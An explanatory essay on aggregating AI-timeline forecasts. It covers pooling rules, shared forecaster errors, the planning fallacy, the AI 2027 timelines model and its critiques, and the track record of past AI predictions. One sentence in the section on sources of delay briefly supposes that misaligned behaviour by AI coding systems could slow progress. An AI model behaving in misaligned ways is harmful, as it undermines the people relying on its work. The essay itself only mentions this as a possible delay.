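Quantile averaging pools whole probability distributions, whereas the geometric mean of odds was developed for the probability of a single event. Supporters and critics of the geometric mean have mostly argued about yes-or-no questions. Whether AI will still not have arrived by a given date is also a yes-or-no question.

Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it is sensitive to extreme forecasts. In an example using Adamczewski's figures, an outsider gives a 10% chance that a milestone will not have arrived by some date, and an insider gives 0.1%. The linear pool of these forecasts is 5.05%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%. If the insider's figure drops to 0.01%, the linear pool falls only to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.33%.

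A second argument concerns external Bayesianity, which means that updating each forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. For example, two forecasts might give survival probabilities of 10% and 50%, and new evidence might be three times as likely if the milestone is delayed as if it is not. The geometric mean of odds pools the forecasts to 25%, which rises to 50% after the update. Updating first turns the forecasts into 25% and 75%, which also pool to 50%. The linear pool lacks this property, because it gives 56% when pooling comes first and 50% when updating comes first.

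The linear pool can be defended as an expression of doubt about which forecaster to trust, in which case the evidence should change the weights as well as the forecasts. The second forecaster considered delay more likely, so she had given the evidence a higher probability, and Bayes' rule raises her weight from 50% to 62.5%. With the new weights, the average of the updated forecasts is also 56%. The linear pool is inconsistent only if the analyst keeps the weights equal after seeing the evidence.

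Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the opposite side. Mennen's main objection is that the probabilities produced by pooling log odds don't add up properly. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into the next 20 years, the 20 years after that, and everything later. Each puts 50% on a different period and 25% on each of the others. Averaging the log odds for each period gives 32.5% three times, for a total of 97.5%. Pooling the survival curve instead keeps the total at 100%, but gives the middle period 35%, although the forecasters as a group treat all three periods alike.

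One commenter suggests rescaling the results to add to 100%. Mennen replies that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. The linear pool gives each period a third, no matter which questions the analyst asks.

Mennen also argues that averaging probabilities suits a common kind of ignorance, in which one source is reliable and nobody knows which. That makes the disagreement over the tail case easier to judge. If w is the chance that the insider's 0.1% is right and the outsider's 10% is wrong, the overall survival probability is

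w × 0.1% + (1 − w) × 10%.

At w = 50% this is 5.05%. To reach the geometric mean's 1.04%, w has to be about 90%. On this view, averaging log odds here means trusting the more confident forecaster nine times as much as the less confident one, solely because of her confidence. The experts in Cooke's panels had a poor record, so that is hard to justify without separate evidence that she knows more.

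Mennen also points out that a single forecaster who is nearly certain for bad reasons can shift the average log odds by almost any amount, the same problem that ESPAI's answers of 0% and 100% caused. In a timeline survey, that person might give a one-in-a-million chance of delay because she never considered the possibility.

A reader answered with a counterexample about a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and the tenth says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) gives about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 20 million, much closer to the nine forecasts. In this case the forecaster with the moderate probability is badly mistaken, and under the linear pool her forecast creates a tail that shouldn't exist.

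Another reader reversed the lottery example so that the dissenter is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine think the chance is tiny because the sequence is long, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid. The ten probabilities could be the same as in the lottery example, so a pooling rule that uses only the probabilities would give the same answer in both cases.

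A commenter's simulation supports averaging log odds under more specific conditions. All the experts follow the same stream of evidence, but each stops watching at an unknown random time. Their forecasts are calibrated, and those who watched longest usually give the most extreme probabilities. Averaging log odds gives these extreme forecasts more weight than averaging probabilities does, and it performed better across a wide range of settings. Some AI forecasters may differ in this way, for instance if staff at AI companies see results months before outsiders do. But the simulation assumes that the experts are calibrated, and real forecasters may give extreme probabilities because they are overconfident, not only because they know more.

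*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out conditions under which the geometric mean of odds is exactly right. One is that both forecasters rely on the same evidence, in which case they should give the same probability and the linear pool would also return it unchanged. Another is that two forecasters have separate evidence and both overstate their log odds by a factor of two. Averaging the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, then corrects the exaggeration. Adding them would be correct for honest independent reports, but would not correct the exaggeration here.

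### Tests on yes-or-no questions

A commenter called SimonM tested several pooling rules on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, most of which had between 34 and 188 forecasters. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, while the log score penalises confident mistakes much more.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, equal weights | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
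|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Extremised geometric mean | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the linear pool on every measure. But giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule, and a linear pool weighted that way easily beat an equally weighted geometric mean. Including old survey answers may similarly make a pooled forecast about AI worse than using a poor pooling rule would.

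The choice of score could in principle favour one pooling rule over another. Neyman and Roughgarden show in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that linear pooling corresponds naturally to the quadratic score, of which the Brier score is a version, and logarithmic pooling to the log score. On Metaculus, however, the geometric mean of odds performed best under both scores.

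The last row in the table shows extremising, which multiplies the average log odds by a number above 1, here 2.5, and so moves the pooled probability further from 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* notes that this improved scores in earlier forecasting tournaments. It can help when forecasters hold different evidence and each is too cautious. On Metaculus it hardly changed the Brier score and made the log score worse, which suggests a few very confident mistakes. In the tail case, the same multiplier would turn a 1.04% chance of delay into about one in 88,000. Sevilla is hesitant to recommend extremising, and there is little reason to use it when forecasters share most of their information.

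More recently, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally got better Brier scores than the mean on similar questions, as it had on Metaculus. The paper pools the first thirty forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament, using only questions where all thirty arrived within two weeks.

These results have a serious gap in the tails. SimonM's calculation sorted forecasts into whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it could not include a forecast of 0.1%. The test covers the range where the rules usually give similar answers and omits the extreme probabilities that Sevilla and Mennen disagree about.

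### What carries over to arrival dates

Of these tests, Cooke's panels most resemble AI surveys, because their experts gave percentiles for quantities they did not routinely forecast, much as ESPAI respondents give dates for stated probabilities. Quantile averaging did badly on Cooke's panels, which is a good reason not to use it for AI timelines. The equally weighted linear pool is a better-supported starting point, although nobody has shown that its tails have the right thickness.

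The Covid forecasts provide evidence against the linear pool in the right tail. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng tested the rules on the later half of the data that Taylor and Meng had used. Averaged over all 52 series, quantile averaging scored 4.5% worse than the linear pool overall but was more accurate in the right tail. The linear pool's 95% intervals were 706 deaths wide on average, compared with 377 for quantile averaging, and its calibration was worse at most probability levels. Taylor and Meng also found that quantile averaging did especially well in the tails of the economic forecasts. A rule can therefore score worse overall and still be more accurate in the right tail, which matters most to someone planning for delay.

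Covid forecasters had advantages that AI forecasters lack. They predicted deaths one to four weeks ahead, saw the results every week, and could correct their models. The organisers also removed clearly unrealistic forecasts before pooling. In those conditions, a wide pooled forecast may mostly reflect a few stray submissions. In a timeline survey, there is no record of outcomes to distinguish careless outliers from well-informed ones.

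AI forecasters also share much of their information, so even a linear pool of their forecasts may be too narrow. Wang and colleagues report that linear pooling can improve calibration when forecasters are overconfident, but the pooled forecast can still be overconfident if they think too much alike.

Most of the improved rules also need a history of outcomes. The classical model needs calibration questions, and Taylor and Meng's method needs past results to set its angle. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes pools of language-model forecasts in which the coefficients of both linear and log-odds rules are fitted to earlier forecasts. There is no comparable training data for AI milestones decades away. Questions about next year's AI systems could supply some once they resolve, but a forecaster who does well on those may have no special insight into a delay of forty years.

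It would take a long track record to show which pooling rule is better calibrated for long delays. In the case of the insider and the outsider, the linear pool gets the better log score if delay occurs in more than about 2.6% of similar cases, and the geometric mean of odds does better if delay is rarer. Twenty independent cases would give little evidence either way, because the chance of seeing no delays among them would be 35% if the linear pool's 5.05% were correct and 81% if the geometric mean's 1.04% were correct.

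## Delays that all forecasters leave out

A pooled forecast leaves out any delay that none of the forecasters considered, whichever pooling rule is used. For example, if they all assume that AI companies will keep getting the chips they want, the pooled forecast won't account for a chip shortage, however many people take part. The size of the error depends on how likely the neglected delays are, and on whether forecasters have also neglected things that would bring the milestone sooner.

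### What averaging can remove

Let T be the true wait until the milestone and xᵢ forecaster i's central estimate. Her error has one part, c, that all the forecasters share and another, eᵢ, that is hers alone:

xᵢ = T + c + eᵢ.

The average of n forecasts is then

x̄ = T + c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

If n forecasters share an error c, and their individual errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error of their average forecast is c² + σ²/n. Suppose a shared mistake shifts every forecast ten years too early, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 years. One forecaster's typical error is then 18 years. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces it to 10.1 years, and averaging 2,778, the number of researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, reduces it only to 10.0.

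Readers cannot detect c from the forecasts alone, because the spread among forecasters depends only on σ. A large panel can therefore produce a narrow error band around an average that is ten years off.

The same limit applies at every point on a survival curve. The linear pool, the median pool, quantile averaging and the geometric mean of odds all give a survival probability between the lowest and highest individual ones. If every panelist puts the chance of a wait over 50 years between 2% and 15%, none of these rules can return 25%. Extremising can give a result outside that range, but it lowers any pooled probability that is already below 50%.

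Often a few forecasters do consider the delay. Suppose an obstacle has a 20% chance of delaying the milestone by more than 50 years, and if it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that the milestone takes that long. The correct probability of a wait of more than 50 years is then 28%. If one forecaster in ten accounts for the obstacle, the linear pool gives 11.8% and the median pool gives 10%.

Shared errors can also make forecasts too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post introducing the successor to the group's AI 2027 model, gives an example. An earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With updated inputs, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If all the members of a panel had relied on the old inputs, their pooled forecast would have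 been too late as well.

### Where a delay could come from

Some delays would be technical. Kokotajlo is generally unconvinced by claims that current methods are about to hit a limit, but he finds two limits especially plausible: AI systems may not learn well from continuing experience, and they may need too much data. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, suspects that modelling the supply of training data separately would lengthen his forecast a little. Halstead suggests that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour could hold back coding systems even as their technical skills keep improving.

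Progress could also slow if computing power and other inputs grow more slowly. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this will happen soon, as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Such limits would probably delay progress rather than end it.

Governments or companies could slow AI deliberately. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, development pauses at about the level of top human experts. A pause at that level would delay superintelligence but come too late to delay an automated coder. Whether a pause lengthens a forecast therefore depends on the milestone being forecast as well as on politics.

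Finally, a war, pandemic or solar flare could disrupt research. One event might also cause several kinds of delay. For example, a war could cut off chip supplies, frighten investors and bring new restrictions on AI, all within a few months.

A forecaster can reasonably consider each of these causes unlikely and still underestimate their combined probability. If four independent causes each have a 10% chance of adding a decade, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Readers can adjust a forecast for a slowdown it openly excludes, but not for a delay that nobody has thought of.

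### Late theses and late buildings

Psychologists have good evidence that people overlook obstacles to their own plans. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied people's tendency to believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. They asked Canadian students when they would finish various tasks and compared the predictions with when the students finished.

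| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Non-academic project | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School assignment, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |

The averages leave out unfinished work, so they understate the delays. Of the 37 thesis students, four had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. Students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), but averaging their predictions would still have given a forecast about three weeks too short.

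Buehler and colleagues also asked the thesis students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as possible. The average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students finished by the date they gave. These pessimistic dates removed most of the average bias in the students' best guesses, but they were no more accurate for individuals. They missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best guesses.

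The students expected to meet the dates they gave. Their confidence averaged 74% for academic projects, about twice the rate at which they met those dates, and 70% for non-academic ones. Telling some of them that researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

In the thinking-aloud study, 71% of the students' thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about possible problems. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. Observers overestimated how long other people would take. A later paper, *Backward planning*, cites evidence that people underestimate completion times for personal, academic and work tasks.

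Some large construction projects have had more dramatic delays. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963, but it opened in 1973, ten years late and scaled down. Canada promised British Columbia a railway within ten years and took fourteen, partly because of an economic depression and political changes. The roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium was 13 years late after strikes and economic problems. Some of these long delays came from causes outside the engineering plan. Buehler and colleagues chose these cases as famous examples of lateness, so we can't use them to estimate how often large projects overrun or by how much on average.

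Promoters of large projects may also understate how long the work will take so that the projects get approved. AI companies that need investors could have a similar motive, but survey respondents and independent forecasters usually have less to gain from predicting an early date.

### Several firms and several routes

The thesis students were predicting their own work, and each had one thesis to finish. Most AI forecasters are not building the system they forecast, so they are more like the observers, who overestimated how long the students would take. Several companies are also trying to reach the same milestone, and it is reached as soon as one succeeds.

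If routes succeed or fail independently, all of them must be late for the milestone to be late:

S(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × … × Sₘ(t).

Suppose each of three routes has a 40% chance of taking more than 20 years. If they are independent, the chance that all three take that long is only 6.4%. A mistake by one company, such as choosing the wrong design, would then matter much less than a similar mistake in a construction project.

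But the companies buy chips from many of the same suppliers and use similar methods. Suppose half of each route's 40% comes from one obstacle that would block all three. There is a 20% chance of this obstacle, and without it each route has a 25% chance of being late. The chance that all three are late is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 21%.

Adding more companies cannot bring the chance of delay below 20%, because competition removes only the delays that affect a single company and leaves the ones that all companies share. Averaging forecasts similarly removes the errors of individual forecasters but leaves their shared errors.

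The planning fallacy is therefore a poor basis for multiplying every AI forecast by, say, 1.6, as one could for the theses. It is better evidence against forecasts made by imagining a sequence of achievements and adding up the time for each. Forecasts that extend a measured trend already reflect past experience, including any delays that slowed the trend.

### How adding steps can thin the tail

A forecast built from steps can have a thin tail even if the forecaster gives each step a wide range. Suppose a milestone requires five steps in sequence, each with a lognormal duration that has a median of one year and a standard deviation of 0.8 in its logarithm. The mean total is 6.9 years whether or not slow steps tend to occur together, but the rest of the forecast depends on whether they do.

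| How the steps are related | Median total | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.3 years | 12 years | 2% |
| Correlation of 0.7 between the logarithms | 5.4 years | 17 years | 7% |
| Always long or short together | 5.0 years | 19 years | 8% |

When the steps are independent, quick steps usually offset slow ones, so the total time is rarely far from its mean. A long total delay is more likely when one cause can slow many steps. A chip shortage, for example, would slow every step that needs large experiments.

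Assuming that the steps are independent makes the median later but long delays less likely, so someone who checked only the median might think the forecast cautious. Modeling the correlation between steps can't make up for leaving one out, because a sixth step with the same distribution would raise the mean from 6.9 to 8.3 years whether or not it was correlated with the others.

### The steps in the AI 2027 model

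*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, used a model to predict when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This AI could do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumed no major catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant supply chain disruption.

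Their preferred method, benchmarks and gaps, started with the date when AI would match the best humans on a set of AI research tasks. It then added time for seven gaps between those tasks and real work. The table gives the medians and 80% intervals for these gaps, in months at the 2024 rate of progress. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

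| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Work without ready feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
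| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |

The simulation assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, because an AI that struggles with one is likely to struggle with others. It also halved the growth of computing power from 2029 and included a gap for unknown difficulties. The resulting forecasts had long tails, even though the simulation added up separate steps. Lifland's median was December 2028, but his 90th percentile fell after 2050. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2044.

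A list of the gaps AI has yet to cross can still be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the criticism that people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they find new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, although the same mistake was still possible.

### When every doubling gets faster

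The model's other method had a much thinner tail. It extended the trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, and he put a 10% chance on it needing more than 1,200 working years.

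He also gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀ months, n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

This never exceeds 10 × T₀, or 45 months, however large n is. The next table applies the median doubling time to Lifland's three growth patterns, without the model's adjustments for cost and for AI speeding up research.

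| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Time to a 10-year horizon | Time to a 1,200-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 45% | 37 months | 41 months |
| The same time | 45% | 73 months | 104 months |
| 10% more time | 10% | 168 months | 365 months |

Raising the requirement from 10 to 1,200 years adds only four months in the superexponential case. Lifland was extremely unsure how capable a superhuman coder would have to be, but this uncertainty could barely lengthen the wait in nearly half his simulations. With this method, his median was August 2027 and his 90th percentile was 2039, at least a decade earlier than with the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

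### titotal's criticisms and the reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) objected that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a date that does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user lowered that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035. The original model also treated the 10% reduction as certain, although it strongly affected the result.

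The curves also fitted the past badly. When run backwards, the model implied that AI tools had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its speed without them. But Jurkovic himself estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%.

To show how weakly METR's 11 data points constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that matched them about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with some argument behind it, gave arrival times for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year to never. In the "never" curve, progress levels off once companies have exhausted the latest improvements. None of Lifland and Jurkovic's three growth patterns allows for such a plateau.

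The AI Futures Project accepted some of this criticism and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The main mistake was in how quickly AI would speed up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant the speedup to rise gradually. In a rise from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, for example, it should have been 1.87 times at the halfway point, but an error in the code made it 3.06. Correcting this would have moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

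This was a common error in the sense defined above, because the forecasters chose different values for the gaps but the same code turned those values into dates. Averaging their results would not have removed the error.

Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 because of criticism from titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, and a few changes of the group's own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The tail changed more than the median. In an intermediate revision from May 2025, the median moved 18 months later, while the 90th percentile moved 13 years later, from 2039 to 2052.

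The group disagreed with titotal about superexponential growth and said it should have given the idea more than 45%. It argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would outperform people on tasks of every length, so its horizon, measured in human time, would be infinite. It also expected skills such as planning and correcting mistakes to carry over from month-long tasks to year-long ones. In the nanosecond test, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because an AI that far behind would still be on the slow part of the curve.

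That answers the nanosecond test well, but an eventual infinite horizon does not show that doublings are already speeding up, or that each takes 10% less time than the last. AI could improve at a steady rate for a decade before accelerating. Lifland's May revision partly allowed for this by starting the faster growth later in many simulations.

The dispute also does not show that the original forecast was far too early. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that progress had run at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model did. The group said that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. A forecaster who varied every input to the old model but kept its structure would have missed most of that shift.

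### Three methods and one answer

In the August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. They were based on METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes that company's software engineers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident than the model.

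His uplift estimate started from his belief that AI made engineers twice as fast, so the gain over unaided work was 1. He expected this gain to double every five months until engineers were 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If AI made them only 1.04 times as fast, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives 44 months.

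The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence if their errors are correlated, as it is for a panel of forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging the methods cuts the typical error by 42% when the errors are independent, but by only 7% when each pair has a correlation of 0.8.

All three methods estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculates when a company will have that much. If chip production falls short, all three dates move later. None of the methods models a shortage of training data separately, and all three assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. The uplift estimate draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the revenue estimate draws on Anthropic's revenue growth.

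Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed. Lifland looked at the simpler uplift model's output before setting his own uplift values.

As a further check, Kokotajlo cited a comparison of progress with AI 2027's pace. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. But the comparison partly measures the speedup of AI research, so it overlaps with the uplift method.

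Each of the three methods depends on a different guess about what an automated coder requires, and the guess about time horizons is especially uncertain. If one of these guesses had been badly wrong, the methods would probably have produced different dates. Their agreement therefore supports Kokotajlo's slight increase in confidence about the date, if the shared assumptions hold. But it gives no reason to lower the chance of a long delay caused by chip shortages, missing data or a political pause, because any of these would make all three dates too early. Halstead, working from the same model, listed several things it left out and ended up less confident than its output implied.

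## What past AI forecasts can and cannot show about delays

If forecasters regularly leave out causes of delay, milestones should arrive late more often than their forecasts imply. Analysts can check this only against events, and they learn about early arrivals first. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave a milestone a median date of 2040. Analysts would know it was early as soon as it arrived in, say, 2025, but they would have to wait until 2040 to know it was late. Statisticians call a forecast censored until its event happens, because until then they know only a lower bound on the date.

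Censoring can make good forecasts look biased. Suppose each of 100 milestones has the same chance of arriving every year and a median wait of ten years, and the forecasters know this exactly. Their record would develop like this:

| Years since the forecast | Arrived before the median date | Arrived after it | Not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
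| 40 | 50 | 44 | 6 |

After five years, an analyst who studied only the milestones reached so far would conclude that the forecasters were far too cautious. After 20 years, two thirds of the milestones reached would still be ones that came early.

The first ESPAI round, in 2016, shows the same pattern. It asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, and for 15 of them the median respondent expected an even chance of success by 2026. Alexander graded the list about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. AI had managed six of those 15 tasks by then, and he counted all six as early. The other nine could not count as late until 2026 was over. Even chances would produce a final total of about seven or eight successes, but the interim count was six early and none late.

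Across the whole list, Alexander counted six tasks as early and six as late, and saw no consistent bias. He was also impressed that only one result, AI's failure so far to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the 10% and 90% dates. But according to the dates that Levermore (2023) lists, only three of the 32 tasks had reached their 90% dates by then. AI had managed two of them, poker and grouping unfamiliar objects, but not Angry Birds. Three tasks are too few to judge how well the forecasts estimated the chance of long delays.

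### Scoring a forecast before its event

An analyst can keep unresolved forecasts in the record by choosing a cutoff date, c, and scoring what each forecast implied up to then. If milestone i has arrived, the forecast earns the logarithm of fᵢ(tᵢ), which measures how steeply its cumulative curve was climbing at the actual date tᵢ. If the milestone has not arrived, the forecast earns the logarithm of its survival probability at the cutoff:

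score = Σ log fᵢ(tᵢ) [arrived by c] + Σ log Sᵢ(c) [not arrived by c].

Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by today, another gave it 30%, and it has not arrived. Their scores are log 0.2 = −1.61 and log 0.7 = −0.36, so the first forecaster already scores worse for expecting it too soon. Forecasters still get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs, as long as the analyst does not choose the cutoff date in response to events.

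The method cannot score the part of a forecast that lies beyond the cutoff. Two people who agree about every year up to 2026 get the same score today, even if one gives a 5% chance that the milestone is not reached by 2100 and the other gives 40%. Forecasts may also put too little probability on the years before the cutoff for their scores to differ much. The 2023 ESPAI gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If that year ends without HLMI, a sceptic who gave it 1% will score only slightly better than the survey, having given the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 rather than 0.90.

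In February 2023, Levermore applied a simpler version of this idea to the 2016 tasks. He judged whether each task was feasible for AI by then and compared the results with the probabilities that respondents had given. He counted ten of the 32 tasks as feasible, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because many of the judgements were subjective. The forecasts implied that about nine would be feasible.

The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.21. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times as long would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the centre of the forecasts was about right over those years. The score is weaker evidence of skill on individual tasks, because giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although choosing that figure would have required knowing in advance how many tasks would be achieved. Levermore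 also rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one that respondents had stated, which made their forecasts look more cautious than they were.

Nine of the 32 tasks had 90% dates within ten years of the survey, so all nine dates have passed. By Levermore's 2023 count, AI had managed four of the nine. The other five were phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. A fresh judgement of those five would be better evidence about long delays than the Brier score for all 32 tasks. If the stated tails were right and the tasks independent, the chance that at least three of the nine would run past their 90% dates would be 5%, and the chance of at least four would be under 1%. Levermore allowed an extra year before counting a failure, because the survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year.

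### Benchmarks that moved faster than expected

Forecasts of AI test scores a few years ahead have mostly been too low. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading.

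| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Across the whole tournament, pooling forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. But the pooled forecasts did not clearly beat a formula that just extended current trends.

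The 2022 round of ESPAI repeated the 32 tasks with mostly new respondents, and its record looks much worse than the 2016 one. By Alexander's count, nine tasks came early and none late, and eight of the nine came before the respondents' 10% dates. No task could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander was writing before then. The eight very early arrivals do count against the panel, although five of them came with the release of ChatGPT three months after the survey. Some of the others had happened before the survey, and those errors show that respondents were unaware of existing AI abilities more than that they judged the future poorly. For example, a program beat poker champions in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027.

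Newer forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025, LEAP's panel forecast how well the best AI system would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected it to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Luck can change the score a lot with so few problems, and counting only the best result favors lucky runs. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, since 14% of 15 problems is about two.

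In April 2026 LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

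The same panel's longer forecast now looks cautious too. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, and Mythos achieved one of them while the survey was still open.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds the same direction of error. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It would have been better to assume that anything a leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

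However, an 18-month window makes it easier to identify forecasts that were too late than forecasts that were too early. A forecast for 2035 proves too late if the event happens within the window, but a forecast can prove too early only if its date falls within those 18 months. This objection applies less to the benchmark results, because every question about a score on a set date resolves on that date, whether progress was fast or slow.

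### Forecasts that ran late

By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of 11 prominent predictions, and only the one about a gold medal in mathematics had come true. The four misses include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site deliberately collects the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than most. It also gives the same verdict to a prediction that comes true six months late and one that is still unmet decades later. Since the speakers rarely gave probabilities, readers can't tell how likely they thought a delay was.

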